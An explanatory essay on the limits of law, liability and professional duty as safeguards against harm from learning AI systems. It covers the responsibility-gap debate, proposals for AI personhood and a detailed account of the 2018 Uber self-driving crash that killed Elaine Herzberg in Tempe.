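# The limits of law and designers' responsibility as safeguards against harmful AI behaviour

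## How law and professional duty are meant to prevent harm

Societies have long guarded against dangerous technology by passing laws about it and by holding the people who design and sell it responsible for what it does. Most proposals for preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) rely on one or both of these safeguards. However, legislators and courts developed them for machines that did what their makers had built them to do, usually with a person at the controls. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about how well the safeguards apply to software that learns from data and acts with little supervision.

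A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include modern spam filters and the large language model behind ChatGPT. Some learning systems also work as AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, while people review few or none of those steps. A system's developer builds or trains it, and its deployer puts it to use in a product or an organisation. For example, the firm that trains a program for reading X-rays is its developer, and a hospital that buys the program is a deployer.

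### Four safeguards

Law and professional duty supply four safeguards between them, and an ordinary car is enough to illustrate three.

Regulation before the fact consists of rules that people must meet before or while they use a system, such as approval, testing, technical standards and duties to report accidents. For example, a carmaker must meet a braking standard before it sells a new model, and nobody may drive the car alone without passing a test. In *We, the Robots?*, Chesterman (2021) defines regulation as public control of a set of activities. This includes taxes, subsidies and the accreditation of professional bodies as well as commands backed by penalties, as long as the control can be traced, however loosely, to state institutions.

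Liability is the legal duty to compensate somebody for harm after it has happened. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, gives the example of a driver who carelessly runs over your foot and may have to pay your medical bills. This is negligence, or liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. If the car instead explodes because of a defective petrol tank and injures your foot, the manufacturer may have to pay. This is product liability, a maker's liability for harm caused by a defective product. Lawmakers can also impose strict liability, under which a party pays even if it took all reasonable care. Germany and Japan treat the owners of ordinary cars this way and require them to have insurance.

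Much of liability law depends on whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, even if not the exact accident. Chesterman gives the example of a hacker who makes a self-driving car crash. The manufacturer could not have known who would attack or when, but such attacks are foreseeable, so he thinks the manufacturer's duty of care probably includes reasonable protection against them. Foreseeability also matters in product liability. In the United States, a claimant who blames a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks. Chesterman concedes that this test has caused difficulties in cases about cutting-edge technology, but thinks they can be overcome.

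Criminal law is concerned with blame, so for most serious crimes a prosecutor must prove a mental element, meaning intent, knowledge or recklessness. A driver who deliberately hits a pedestrian commits a grave crime, but one who causes the same injury after losing consciousness without warning may commit none. Many traffic offences have no mental element, but they still require a person who can be held responsible. When a camera catches a speeding car in Singapore, the law presumes that the registered owner is responsible unless the owner identifies someone else.

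Professional duty works from inside the workplace, through codes of conduct, licences and the right to refuse work. Suppose an engineer checks the plans for a road bridge and finds the supports too weak. Her profession's code requires her to put public safety ahead of her employer's schedule. Where the law demands a licensed engineer's signature, her refusal stops the project, and she can lose her licence for signing carelessly. Without these legal requirements, she could only try to persuade her employer. Grumbach, Resta and Torlone (2024), in *Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, make the same point about statements of AI ethics, which by themselves neither bind anyone nor give victims a remedy.

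Countries balance these safeguards differently. Grumbach and colleagues contrast the United States, which leaves a great deal to lawyers, juries and inventive judges after harm has occurred, with the European Union, which prefers to set duties in advance. They attribute the difference much more to history and culture than to any finding about which approach works better.

### What the safeguards need

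Each safeguard works only in favourable circumstances. Six conditions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Foresight: someone could foresee this kind of harm.
2. Control: someone had the power to change, restrain or stop the system.
3. An identifiable party: victims, prosecutors or regulators can tell which person or company answers for the system.
4. Ability to pay: that party has the assets or the insurance to cover the harm. Lawyers call a party without them judgment-proof, and the prospect of a lawsuit deters it too little.
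5. An informed authority: a regulator, court or licensing board knows what developers are building and understands it well enough to judge it.
6. Time: people can act between the first sign of danger and the harm, or at least between one harm and the next.

The safeguards do not all depend on the same conditions.

| Safeguard | Depends mainly on | Can largely do without |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation before the fact | Foresight (1), control (2), an identifiable party (3), an informed authority (5), time (6) | Ability to pay (4) |
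| Liability for negligence | Foresight (1), control (2), an identifiable party (3), ability to pay (4) | An authority informed in advance (5) |
| Strict liability | An identifiable party (3), ability to pay (4) | Foresight (1) |
| Criminal law | Foresight (1) and control (2), usually by way of the mental element; an identifiable party (3) | Ability to pay (4) |
| Professional duty | Foresight (1), control (2) and time (6) on the part of the professional; an informed authority (5) where there is a licence to lose | Ability to pay (4) |

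Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. A claimant suing over a faulty petrol tank may not need to show that anyone was careless, but one who challenges the whole design may have to argue about which risks were foreseeable.

Strict liability is attractive for a new technology because victims don't have to prove what anyone could have known about its risks. However, it depends more on the defendant's ability to pay, and the usual solution is compulsory insurance, such as the third-party motor insurance Britain has required since 1930. Chesterman notes that New Zealand, Israel and Sweden already have schemes that compensate accident victims regardless of fault, which makes it less important to identify a responsible party. These schemes help victims, but they probably give manufacturers less reason to be careful than lawsuits would.

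A court can award compensation years after an injury, but liability helps prevent harm only when a company changes what it sells after paying damages or seeing a competitor pay them. That takes at least one round of harm and often several, so liability is a poor protection against a harm too large for any court to remedy.

### Autonomy, opacity and speed

The six conditions were never fully present, even for cars and bridges. According to Chesterman, AI systems add three distinct difficulties: autonomy, opacity and speed.

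Chesterman first distinguishes autonomy from automation. Cruise control is automated because it holds the car's speed while a driver supervises. An autonomous vehicle makes decisions without a driver's input, and may have no driver. Older rules often assume that a vehicle has one. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic provides that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver", and most traffic offences are offences by drivers. Autonomy therefore first undermines control (condition 2) and the identifiable party (condition 3). Chesterman thinks civil liability can cope, because responsibility can move from drivers to manufacturers and software providers without changing the underlying legal concepts. He is much less confident about criminal law, since blame is harder to transfer than financial liability.

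He also distinguishes three objections to autonomy, which call for different answers. The first concerns the practical management of risk, to which testing, liability and insurance are all relevant. The second is the moral objection that perhaps a machine should not make certain decisions, even if it makes them well, and it arises most sharply with weapons. The third concerns the legitimacy of a public authority letting an algorithm make decisions that affect people's rights. Better compensation does not address the second or third objection.

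Opacity also comes in three kinds. Some programs are merely too complicated for non-specialists, and an expert witness can explain them. Others are secret because a company is protecting its commercial interests, and a court can order disclosure. But some machine-learning techniques produce systems whose workings are difficult or impossible to explain, and Chesterman sees no comparable remedy for these. This third kind weakens foresight (condition 1) and leaves regulators and courts with less understanding than condition 5 requires. Even if a sentencing algorithm were fair to convicted people as a class, a defendant could rightly challenge a sentence that nobody can justify in his own case. Regulators have begun to settle for after-the-fact explanations of adverse decisions instead of insight into how a system decides. Chesterman worries that these explanations help only people who know they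 have been harmed, and he would add impact assessments, audits and an ombudsperson.

Chesterman uses "speed" to mean how fast machines operate, not how fast the technology improves. His first example is divorce papers, which were public records for decades. Few employers would find them while the only copy was on paper in a government office. Searchable databases ended that protection without any change in the rule. Computers also now trade shares and adjust prices, both lawful activities, faster than lawmakers thought possible when they wrote securities and competition law. Exchanges can slow this down with circuit-breakers, which are rules that halt trading. Chesterman calls many of these problems practical rather than conceptual, but he holds that current ways of slowing decisions down will not solve all of them. Speed strains the condition of time (6), and with it control (2), because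 a supervisor with the authority to stop a system may not have enough time to do so.

Learning makes each difficulty worse. The developers of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, gave it only the rules, and it worked out its own strategies and became better than any human player. They could foresee that it would play well, but not which moves it would make. If a similar system caused harm in an equally novel way, it would be hard to say what its developers should have known. Some philosophers conclude that nobody could fairly be blamed, a situation they call a responsibility gap. Chesterman does not go that far, and holds that existing law, suitably interpreted, can deal with many of the challenges AI presents, but not all.

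### The Collingridge dilemma

Doubts about foresight and control are older than machine learning. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, set out two requirements for avoiding a technology's bad effects: people must know that the effects exist or are coming, and they must be able to change the technology. These correspond to conditions 1 and 2, and he argued that they are seldom met together. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify restricting it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

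Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but they could not predict air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Seventy years later the effects were plain, but whole economies depended on the car. Collingridge argued that a developed technology is hard to change because people must also change the many other technologies that rely on it. The same may be true of software. A developer can send out an update overnight, but the hospitals, shops and other programs that depend on the code may be harder to change.

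Collingridge saw no hope in better prediction. He recommended "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. He also advised keeping several technical options open to avoid relying on any one. Genus and Stirling add that a system of many small units allows more flexibility than one of a few large, expensive units.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, argues that keeping a technology corrigible requires some of the foresight that Collingridge said nobody has. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. If it was impossible in 1908 to foresee air pollution from cars, it was also impossible to estimate the cost of monitoring it. Croy's answer is that knowledge comes by degrees. Although the electric car was a new technology in 1990, people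 could forecast its consequences far better than those of the car in 1908, because they had the earlier car to learn from.

This seems right, and it makes the dilemma less severe without removing it. Condition 1 is usually a matter of degree. A regulator facing a new AI system usually knows something from earlier systems, but that knowledge helps only if it covers the harm in question.

### The pacing problem

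Even when people know what a technology does, the law may come too late, because technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it. This is known as the pacing problem. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) argued in their book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* that the gap was widening because science and technology were speeding up while oversight mechanisms were slowing down.

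Andrew Askland's introduction to that volume describes how the gap opens. Drafters write a privacy rule for the practices they can see. Companies then adopt practices that the wording does not cover, so the rule stays in force but governs less and less. Elsewhere there may be no rule at all. Askland adds that the problem extends to courts, since a judge who applies an old principle to a new case will misapply it, however sound, if they misunderstand the technology. In the terms used above, the pacing problem is a failure of time (condition 6) that tends to cause a failure of informed authority (condition 5).

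Even an agency that kept pace with a technology could lack the power to address the harm that matters. Marchant told ASU News, in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), that regulators have traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raise questions of privacy, autonomy and human enhancement that lie outside traditional government regulation.

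The pacing problem is distinct from Collingridge's dilemma, though the two are easily confused. A parliament that could legislate overnight would still face the dilemma, since it would not know what to forbid. The pacing problem would remain even if everyone agreed on what to forbid, because hearings, drafting and litigation would still take years.

Some writers reject the worry that law lags behind technology, or at least the conclusion usually drawn from it. The worry is often expressed in Larry Downes's formula that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Technology Liberation Front's *three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) traces part of the idea's appeal to technological determinism, the belief that technology acts on society from outside and people don't shape its course. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that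 the intuitive and widespread view that rapid technical change calls for equally rapid lawmaking is often wrong. The drafting of the EU's AI Act provides some evidence of how far lawmakers actually fall behind.

Governments also delay regulating AI on purpose, and would do so even if legislatures worked much faster. According to a 2018 review of Singapore's penal code, cited by Chesterman, no country had yet made specific rules on criminal liability for AI, and going first might drive away leading companies. Chesterman takes this concern seriously but points out that waiting also has drawbacks: Facebook built a business on personal data while data protection law was still at an early stage. He also argues that no state can regulate AI alone, and that China and the United States, which have the most leverage over global rules, are among the states more wary of them.

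Marchant later proposed relying on soft law, meaning standards, guidelines and codes that set expectations without the force of legislation. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he borrows Churchill's remark about democracy to call soft law perhaps the worst form of governance except for all the others. Soft law eases the time pressure because a professional body or a group of companies can revise a guideline without waiting for a parliament. But it lacks the binding duties and the remedies for victims that regulation and liability provide, so it places more responsibility on the developers who are supposed to follow it.

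## The argument that no one can answer for what a learning machine does

Holding developers more responsible makes sense only if they can fairly answer for what their systems do. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of learning machines increasingly cannot, and that nobody else can either. Much of the later debate consists of attempts to extend, narrow or refute his argument.

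### Matthias's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control, meaning that they could freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual tells people who has control. An operator who knows what the machine will do answers for the results of using it, and the manufacturer answers if the machine behaves in some other way.
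3. The makers of learning machines lose knowledge and control step by step as their methods move away from written code.
4. Operators do not gain what the makers lose, because the machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour and often nobody can supervise it closely.
5. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
6. Society must either give up such machines or accept this gap. Matthias thinks giving them up is unrealistic, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and automated diagnosis.

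The manual divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer even for a candle, where everybody knows the manual's contents without reading them. You are responsible if you burn down your house with a candle that works normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame. In his example, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Society bears the cost. He then supposes that the vehicle learns, by storing pictures of the ground it has crossed and how easy each crossing was, and that it picks a route into a hole. The technician did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on facts it collected only after landing.

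His more everyday example is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay.

### From written code to agents

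The argument depends mostly on the premise that makers lose control, which Matthias supports with a short history of programming. A conventional programmer writes every instruction. She can inspect, explain and correct the whole program, so she is responsible for any error.

The programmer of an expert system, such as one for diagnosing engine faults, writes facts and rules that the software uses to search for conclusions. She no longer determines the order of the steps, but she can still read and correct each rule.

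A neural network has no such list of rules. Its trainers show it examples, and a procedure adjusts thousands or billions of numerical weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The trainers can test the network and watch what it does, but according to Matthias, they cannot directly see what it has learned or, more importantly, what it has failed to learn.

Reinforcement learning, which improves a system by trial and error, can also remove the line between training and use. For example, lifts that learn from traffic must adapt when a week-long conference fills the 34th floor, then adapt back when it ends. Even if there is a mathematical proof that the system will eventually perform well, it will make mistakes while it learns, and its designer has to permit them. Genetic programming goes further, because simulated evolution produces the program itself. Agents also act where their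 makers cannot see them, so a maker may hear of a fault only long after it occurs.

This account fits machines that keep learning after sale better than it fits most current language models. A developer typically finishes training a model before releasing it, and can test the same weights that customers will use. But the model's behaviour also depends on instructions, documents and tools that the developer never sees. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that choose the means to a goal set by the user. It also cites work on "runtime behavioural drift", a shift in an agent's conduct as its interactions accumulate. So developers can lose control of a model's behaviour even if it stops learning at release.

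### Weapons that choose their targets

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asked who would be responsible for the crime.

The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. A system that learns and chooses will also do things they could not predict, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

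Sparrow argues that the more the weapon's own choices determine who dies, the less fair it is to hold the commander who sent it responsible, even though officers already answer for artillery shells that go astray. He thinks the machine itself can't be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and a machine cannot suffer. Since a just war requires that someone answer for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He therefore recommends giving up the machines, at least in war, which is the option Matthias dismissed.

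*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) replies that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, and that the danger lies in commanders treating machine outputs as "moral insulation". This is partly persuasive, since an officer who releases a weapon whose choices nobody can predict has taken a risk and can answer for taking it. But taking that risk is a lesser wrong than ordering the killing of surrendering soldiers, and this reply leaves open who answers for the difference.

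### What a system learns after sale

The legal counterpart of Matthias's argument concerns causation. In many legal systems, a person whose carelessness contributed to a harm can escape liability if a court treats a later event as a superseding cause. For example, if a builder leaves a ladder unsecured and a stranger uses it to break in and attack somebody, a court might decide that the attack relieves the builder of liability.

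Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) suggests that courts could view a learning system's experiences after sale in the same way, since even the most careful designer can neither control nor predict them. Victims might then have no way to get compensation. One of his examples of unexpected behaviour is C-Path, a program that learned to estimate the prospects of cancer patients. Pathologists suspected that it might be useful to study the tissue around a tumour as well as the tumour itself, but C-Path found that, for breast cancer, the surrounding tissue was the better guide.

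Scherer presents this as a risk rather than as settled law, and he gives the best reason for courts to resist it. Designers want systems that find solutions people would miss, so they intend unforeseen behaviour in general even when they do not intend a particular act. This weakens a company's defence that it did not foresee what its system would do, if it sold the system for that ability. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, as Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains.

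If courts might fail victims afterwards, regulators would have to act earlier, and Scherer sees four obstacles to that. AI development can be discreet, because it needs little physical infrastructure; diffuse, because dozens of people in different countries may work on one project; discrete, because separate teams may design components without coordinating; and opaque, because outsiders may be unable to detect a harmful feature even when they examine the system. All four make it harder to meet the condition of an informed authority (condition 5). The point about infrastructure now holds least well, since training the largest models takes enormous data centres, but it still applies to small teams that modify a model somebody else has released.

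Scherer still sees a role for regulation. He expects large corporations to do much of the development, which would give regulators companies they can regulate, and he proposes an agency that would certify AI systems. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability.

### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Scherer both ask who should bear the consequences of harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is only part of what people mean by responsibility. They distinguish four kinds, and AI can weaken each of them. Suppose a public hospital uses a learning system to read X-rays, and the system misses a patient's tumour.

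| Gap | What is at stake | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Whether anyone deserves blame, because of what they intended, knew or controlled | The doctor, the hospital and the developer each have a fair excuse, since none could have predicted this error |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The doctor cannot tell the patient why she received the all-clear |
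| Public accountability | The duty of public bodies to explain their decisions to a public forum | Managers cannot justify the system to a health committee, because a private contractor designed it and keeps the details secret |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, with the ability and motivation to fulfil it | The engineers thought their job was to raise the test score, and never asked which patients the system might fail |

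Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that this gap predates AI, since large organisations have long caused harm through so many small contributions that no individual deserves much blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Learning systems make it worse by adding contributors and making the combined result harder to predict.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. The patient may receive compensation without learning what caused the error, and even an explanation does not give the engineers a reason to look for the next error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn that a gap in culpability can increase the desire for a scapegoat. For example, after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company.

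### Foreseeing a kind of harm

The most direct challenge to Matthias accepts that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do next, and denies that this settles who is responsible. Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, takes this position in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he holds that people can be responsible for known kinds of failure without foreseeing every output. He traces responsibility through five layers of human choice:

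1. The objective, meaning what the developer sets the system to optimise.
2. Training and alignment, including the data, the design of the model and the feedback that shapes it.
3. Deployment, which covers the intended users, the permissions and the safeguards.
4. The user's instructions, including attempts to manipulate the system.
5. Continuing care, meaning that somebody monitors the system and responds to failures.

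Hilbert would have courts ask, at each layer, who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. Courts would also consider whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, as in American claims about product design. No one would be liable merely for being part of the chain.

The lift's designers chose to minimise overall waiting time, which can sometimes mean leaving one person stranded. They could not have known that it would be this executive on this day, but they could have foreseen that someone would wait far too long, and they could have limited any single wait. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then injures a child. This supports his argument even less, because nobody needs to predict the gallop to know that a toy running around a flat may hit a child. In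 a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but on Hilbert's approach it is close to the main one.

The strength of Hilbert's reply depends on how broadly the harm is described. Almost no accident is foreseeable if the developer must have foreseen the particular act, but every accident is if the developer need only have foreseen that an AI system might do something harmful. The broader test would make negligence almost the same as strict liability, so courts have to find a standard between the two. Corporate Compliance Insights lists categories that claimants can already cite as known risks, including bias, misuse, excessive reliance on the system and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. But Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst,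 who proposes that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. Hilbert's argument therefore seems strong for failures that resemble earlier ones but much weaker for new kinds of harm.

Enforcement is a separate problem, and Hilbert identifies four weaknesses in it: several companies may have contributed to one injury, the evidence may lie inside an opaque system, later changes may alter the system's behaviour, and lawsuits take years. For shared injuries, he suggests following the American Superfund law on hazardous waste, which can make one polluter pay for a whole clean-up if nobody can divide the harm. For hidden evidence, he suggests that courts could presume the company was careless once foreseeable harm has occurred, unless it shows otherwise. Courts do not yet generally apply either proposal to AI.

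### Liability without blame

A weakness in Matthias's argument is that he mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. Strict liability makes someone pay whether or not they deserve blame, so a developer could not escape it by arguing that its system was unpredictable. The DT Next editorial *Product liability* compares such a developer to the owner of a tiger that bites a neighbour, and mentions that lawmakers applied the same rule to early aircraft.

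Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard also draw on the law of animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a small pet dog, and its owner must fix mistakes and compensate people. A system that controls a vehicle is more like a pit bull, which still has an owner but needs closer regulation. The comparison also shows that strict liability stops working when there is no owner to sue, as may happen when thousands of developers copy and modify an open-source model. The missing condition is then an identifiable party (condition 3) rather than foresight.

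Regulators can similarly require a firm to achieve a result. For example, a bank may have to treat its customers fairly whether a clerk or an AI agent handles their complaints. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, agree that autonomy does not stop regulators from holding firms responsible. But they doubt the usual basis for doing so, which is that the firm's staff can foresee and control the risks. The developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and a bank that knows how it uses the model may never hear of those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm mainly responsible and extend duties to its suppliers.

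This seems the right response to the problem of compensation. It helps less with prevention, because a firm that must deliver a result may not know how. In a related complaint about what they call legal solutionism, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that new liability rules may ensure that someone pays but leave the people who design and use AI no surer of their own duties.

### Philosophers who deny the gap

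*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) cites Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs among the philosophers who think there is no responsibility gap to fill. Tigard argues that holding people responsible involves several practices, such as demanding an explanation or correcting behaviour, and that people can adapt these to new technology. Königs asks critics of AI to specify when gaps would occur and why anyone should worry about them.

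Calderonio himself argues that AI systems do not act in the relevant sense, because a person must always start them and give them a purpose. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once someone presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. He argues that the robots have not decided anything, since their program allowed for adaptation from the beginning. This may show that blaming the robots is a mistake, but it does not show that the person who pressed the button knew enough to be blamed instead. Calderonio concedes that holding that person entirely responsible may be too much.

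Others object to the vocabulary. An article on AIhub points out that "autonomy" in moral philosophy means the capacity to act on principles one has endorsed on reflection, a capacity no current AI system has. Explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" therefore draws attention away from the people who trained it and set its permissions. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Fortune (2026), makes a similar complaint about the phrase "going rogue".

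The deeper disagreement is about when the absence of blame is a problem. *Responsibility Gaps*, a scholarly overview, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel somebody should bear. The vehicle lost in a sandstorm leaves no gap on this definition, because few people feel that anyone should be blamed. Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think many AI accidents are similar. We accept that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI accidents too, provided that the technology reduces risk overall and for each person affected, and that it fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

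Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but it is an open question whether anyone can set a comparable standard for systems whose behaviour emerges from training. They seem to be right about this, and the answer probably differs between a lift and a general-purpose agent.

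### Electronic persons

If no human can answer for what a machine does, the law could hold the machine itself responsible. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term option, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and by 2020 the Parliament had dropped it.

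The proposal does not require anyone to believe that robots are conscious, since companies are legal persons and nobody thinks they have feelings. Joel Leibo and colleagues defend a version of this view in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that society can split up, so an AI agent that makes contracts could be sanctioned without having a human being's other rights. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein offer a different reason in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They think the rights to own property, make contracts and sue would give advanced systems a stake in peaceful cooperation with people.

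Critics mainly fear that companies would use electronic persons to avoid liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in 2017 that a company could assign a risky activity to a robot with its own legal personality and leave victims to sue the robot. Air Canada later tried a simpler form of this defence, arguing unsuccessfully that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity.

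Personhood may also be unnecessary. Daniel Gervais and John Nay separate the question of whether an AI system is a legal person from that of who the law should attribute its behaviour to. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* quotes their summary: "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." Courts already attribute employees' conduct to employers, and could attribute an AI agent's conduct to its developer, deployer or user.

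In practice, an electronic person would own only what somebody had given it, so unless the law required otherwise, it would probably be judgment-proof (condition 4). Lawmakers could make the company behind it provide capital or insurance, but they could require the same of the company without creating a new legal person.

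## Deaths in self-driving and driver-assisted cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 in which Uber had installed its experimental driving system. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency.

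The crash is a good test of Matthias's claim that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does, because the car recorded almost everything that happened. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign legal fault.

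### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg. After that, most of the information came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | It reclassified her as "other", an unknown object, and predicted that she would stay still |
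| 4.2 | Vehicle, staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "Other", staying still and partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; it was too late to steer around her |
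| 0.2 | An alarm sounded, and the software began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object with no known direction of travel. Uber also had not designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

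Uber's engineers had also restricted the car's braking. If avoiding a collision would take hard braking, the software waited for one second, without alerting the safety driver, in case the danger was a false alarm or she took over. If the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

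The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research in Britain staged the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and was testing with Volvo's system switched on.

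### Uber's safety practices and Arizona's oversight

Both braking systems were restricted or off, so Herzberg's safety depended on Vasquez. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

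It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its safety drivers and a failure to deal with automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to an automated system that seldom fails. Complacency grows as the system becomes more reliable, and Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

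Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then had one person do the work of both, which allowed it to run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the safety driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the rule against using phones. The company had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

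So Uber knew, or could easily have found out, that some of its safety drivers were looking at their phones. It also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, because it trained its safety drivers to watch for them. Uber therefore had both foresight and control (conditions 1 and 2).

Arizona lacked an informed authority (condition 5), largely because it had chosen not to have one. A company testing cars with someone inside did not have to apply for permission or submit a safety plan, and Uber submitted nothing. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to submit safety reports but neither required nor assessed them. It had received 16 reports by late 2019. California, which required a permit for testing, had approved 62 by January of that year.

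The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as another contributing factor. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. Pennsylvania did more, with 2018 guidance that asked for either a second person or extra driver training in tests above 25 mph. Officials there said the crash had significantly influenced the guidance.

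### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019). Because of the settlement, no civil court had to decide how much Uber was at fault.

The criminal case went first to Polk, the county attorney of Yavapai County. In a letter of March 2019, she explained that her office had taken over the charging decision because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had previously worked with Uber (Polk, 2019). She concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*) and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further.

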